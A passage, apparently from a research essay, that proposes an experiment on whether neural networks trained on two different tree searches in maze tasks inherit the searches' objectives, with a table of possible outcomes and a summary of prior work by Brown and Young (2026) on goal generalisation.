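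The design cannot test whether a network inherits a goal from the search if the two value functions agree on every position that the searches visit. In that case, both searches produce identical targets, so the two sets of networks learn from the same data and differ only by chance. Their behavior would still show which goal this kind of network tends to learn.

The training data therefore needs to reflect the difference between the two searches. Some training coins could be slightly dented, so that B values them less than A does without changing which move is best. In the two-move example, suppose A's values are −0.2 and +0.4 and B's are +0.2 and +0.4. Both searches prefer the second move, but after 100 simulations A's visit shares are 0.13 and 0.87, while B's are 0.34 and 0.66. The two searches would then produce different data for networks trained on visit shares, but still the same data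 for networks trained on chosen moves. Comparing the two kinds of network would show whether training on visit shares transmits an objective.

The last step is to edit the networks. Researchers would use a few mazes to learn a transformation that turns a gold-seeking network into a round-seeking one, then apply it in mazes with new layouts and objects. They would also have to confirm that the network still represents each object's colour, shape and location correctly, because the edit might have changed only those representations and left the objective the same.

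| Result in unfamiliar mazes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Networks follow their own search's values, and one edit switches their choices everywhere | They inherited an objective that is separate from their choices |
| Networks follow their own search's values, but each edit works only in some mazes | They inherited preferences spread over many heuristics |
| Both sets of networks prefer the same objects | The network's design or the training data determined the goal |
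| Networks choose erratically | They learned no goal that extends beyond the training mazes |

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest work is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which used rewards instead of a search. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, and most of the agents had a second object to pursue afterwards. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not had to choose between in training.

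The choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fitting. Such scores describe a behavioral objective but do not show that the network computes anything similar. They would be a good way to measure the first part of the two-search experiment.

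Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. The distilled networks should therefore start from random weights, because a pretrained language model's existing preferences could obscure what it learned from the two searches.
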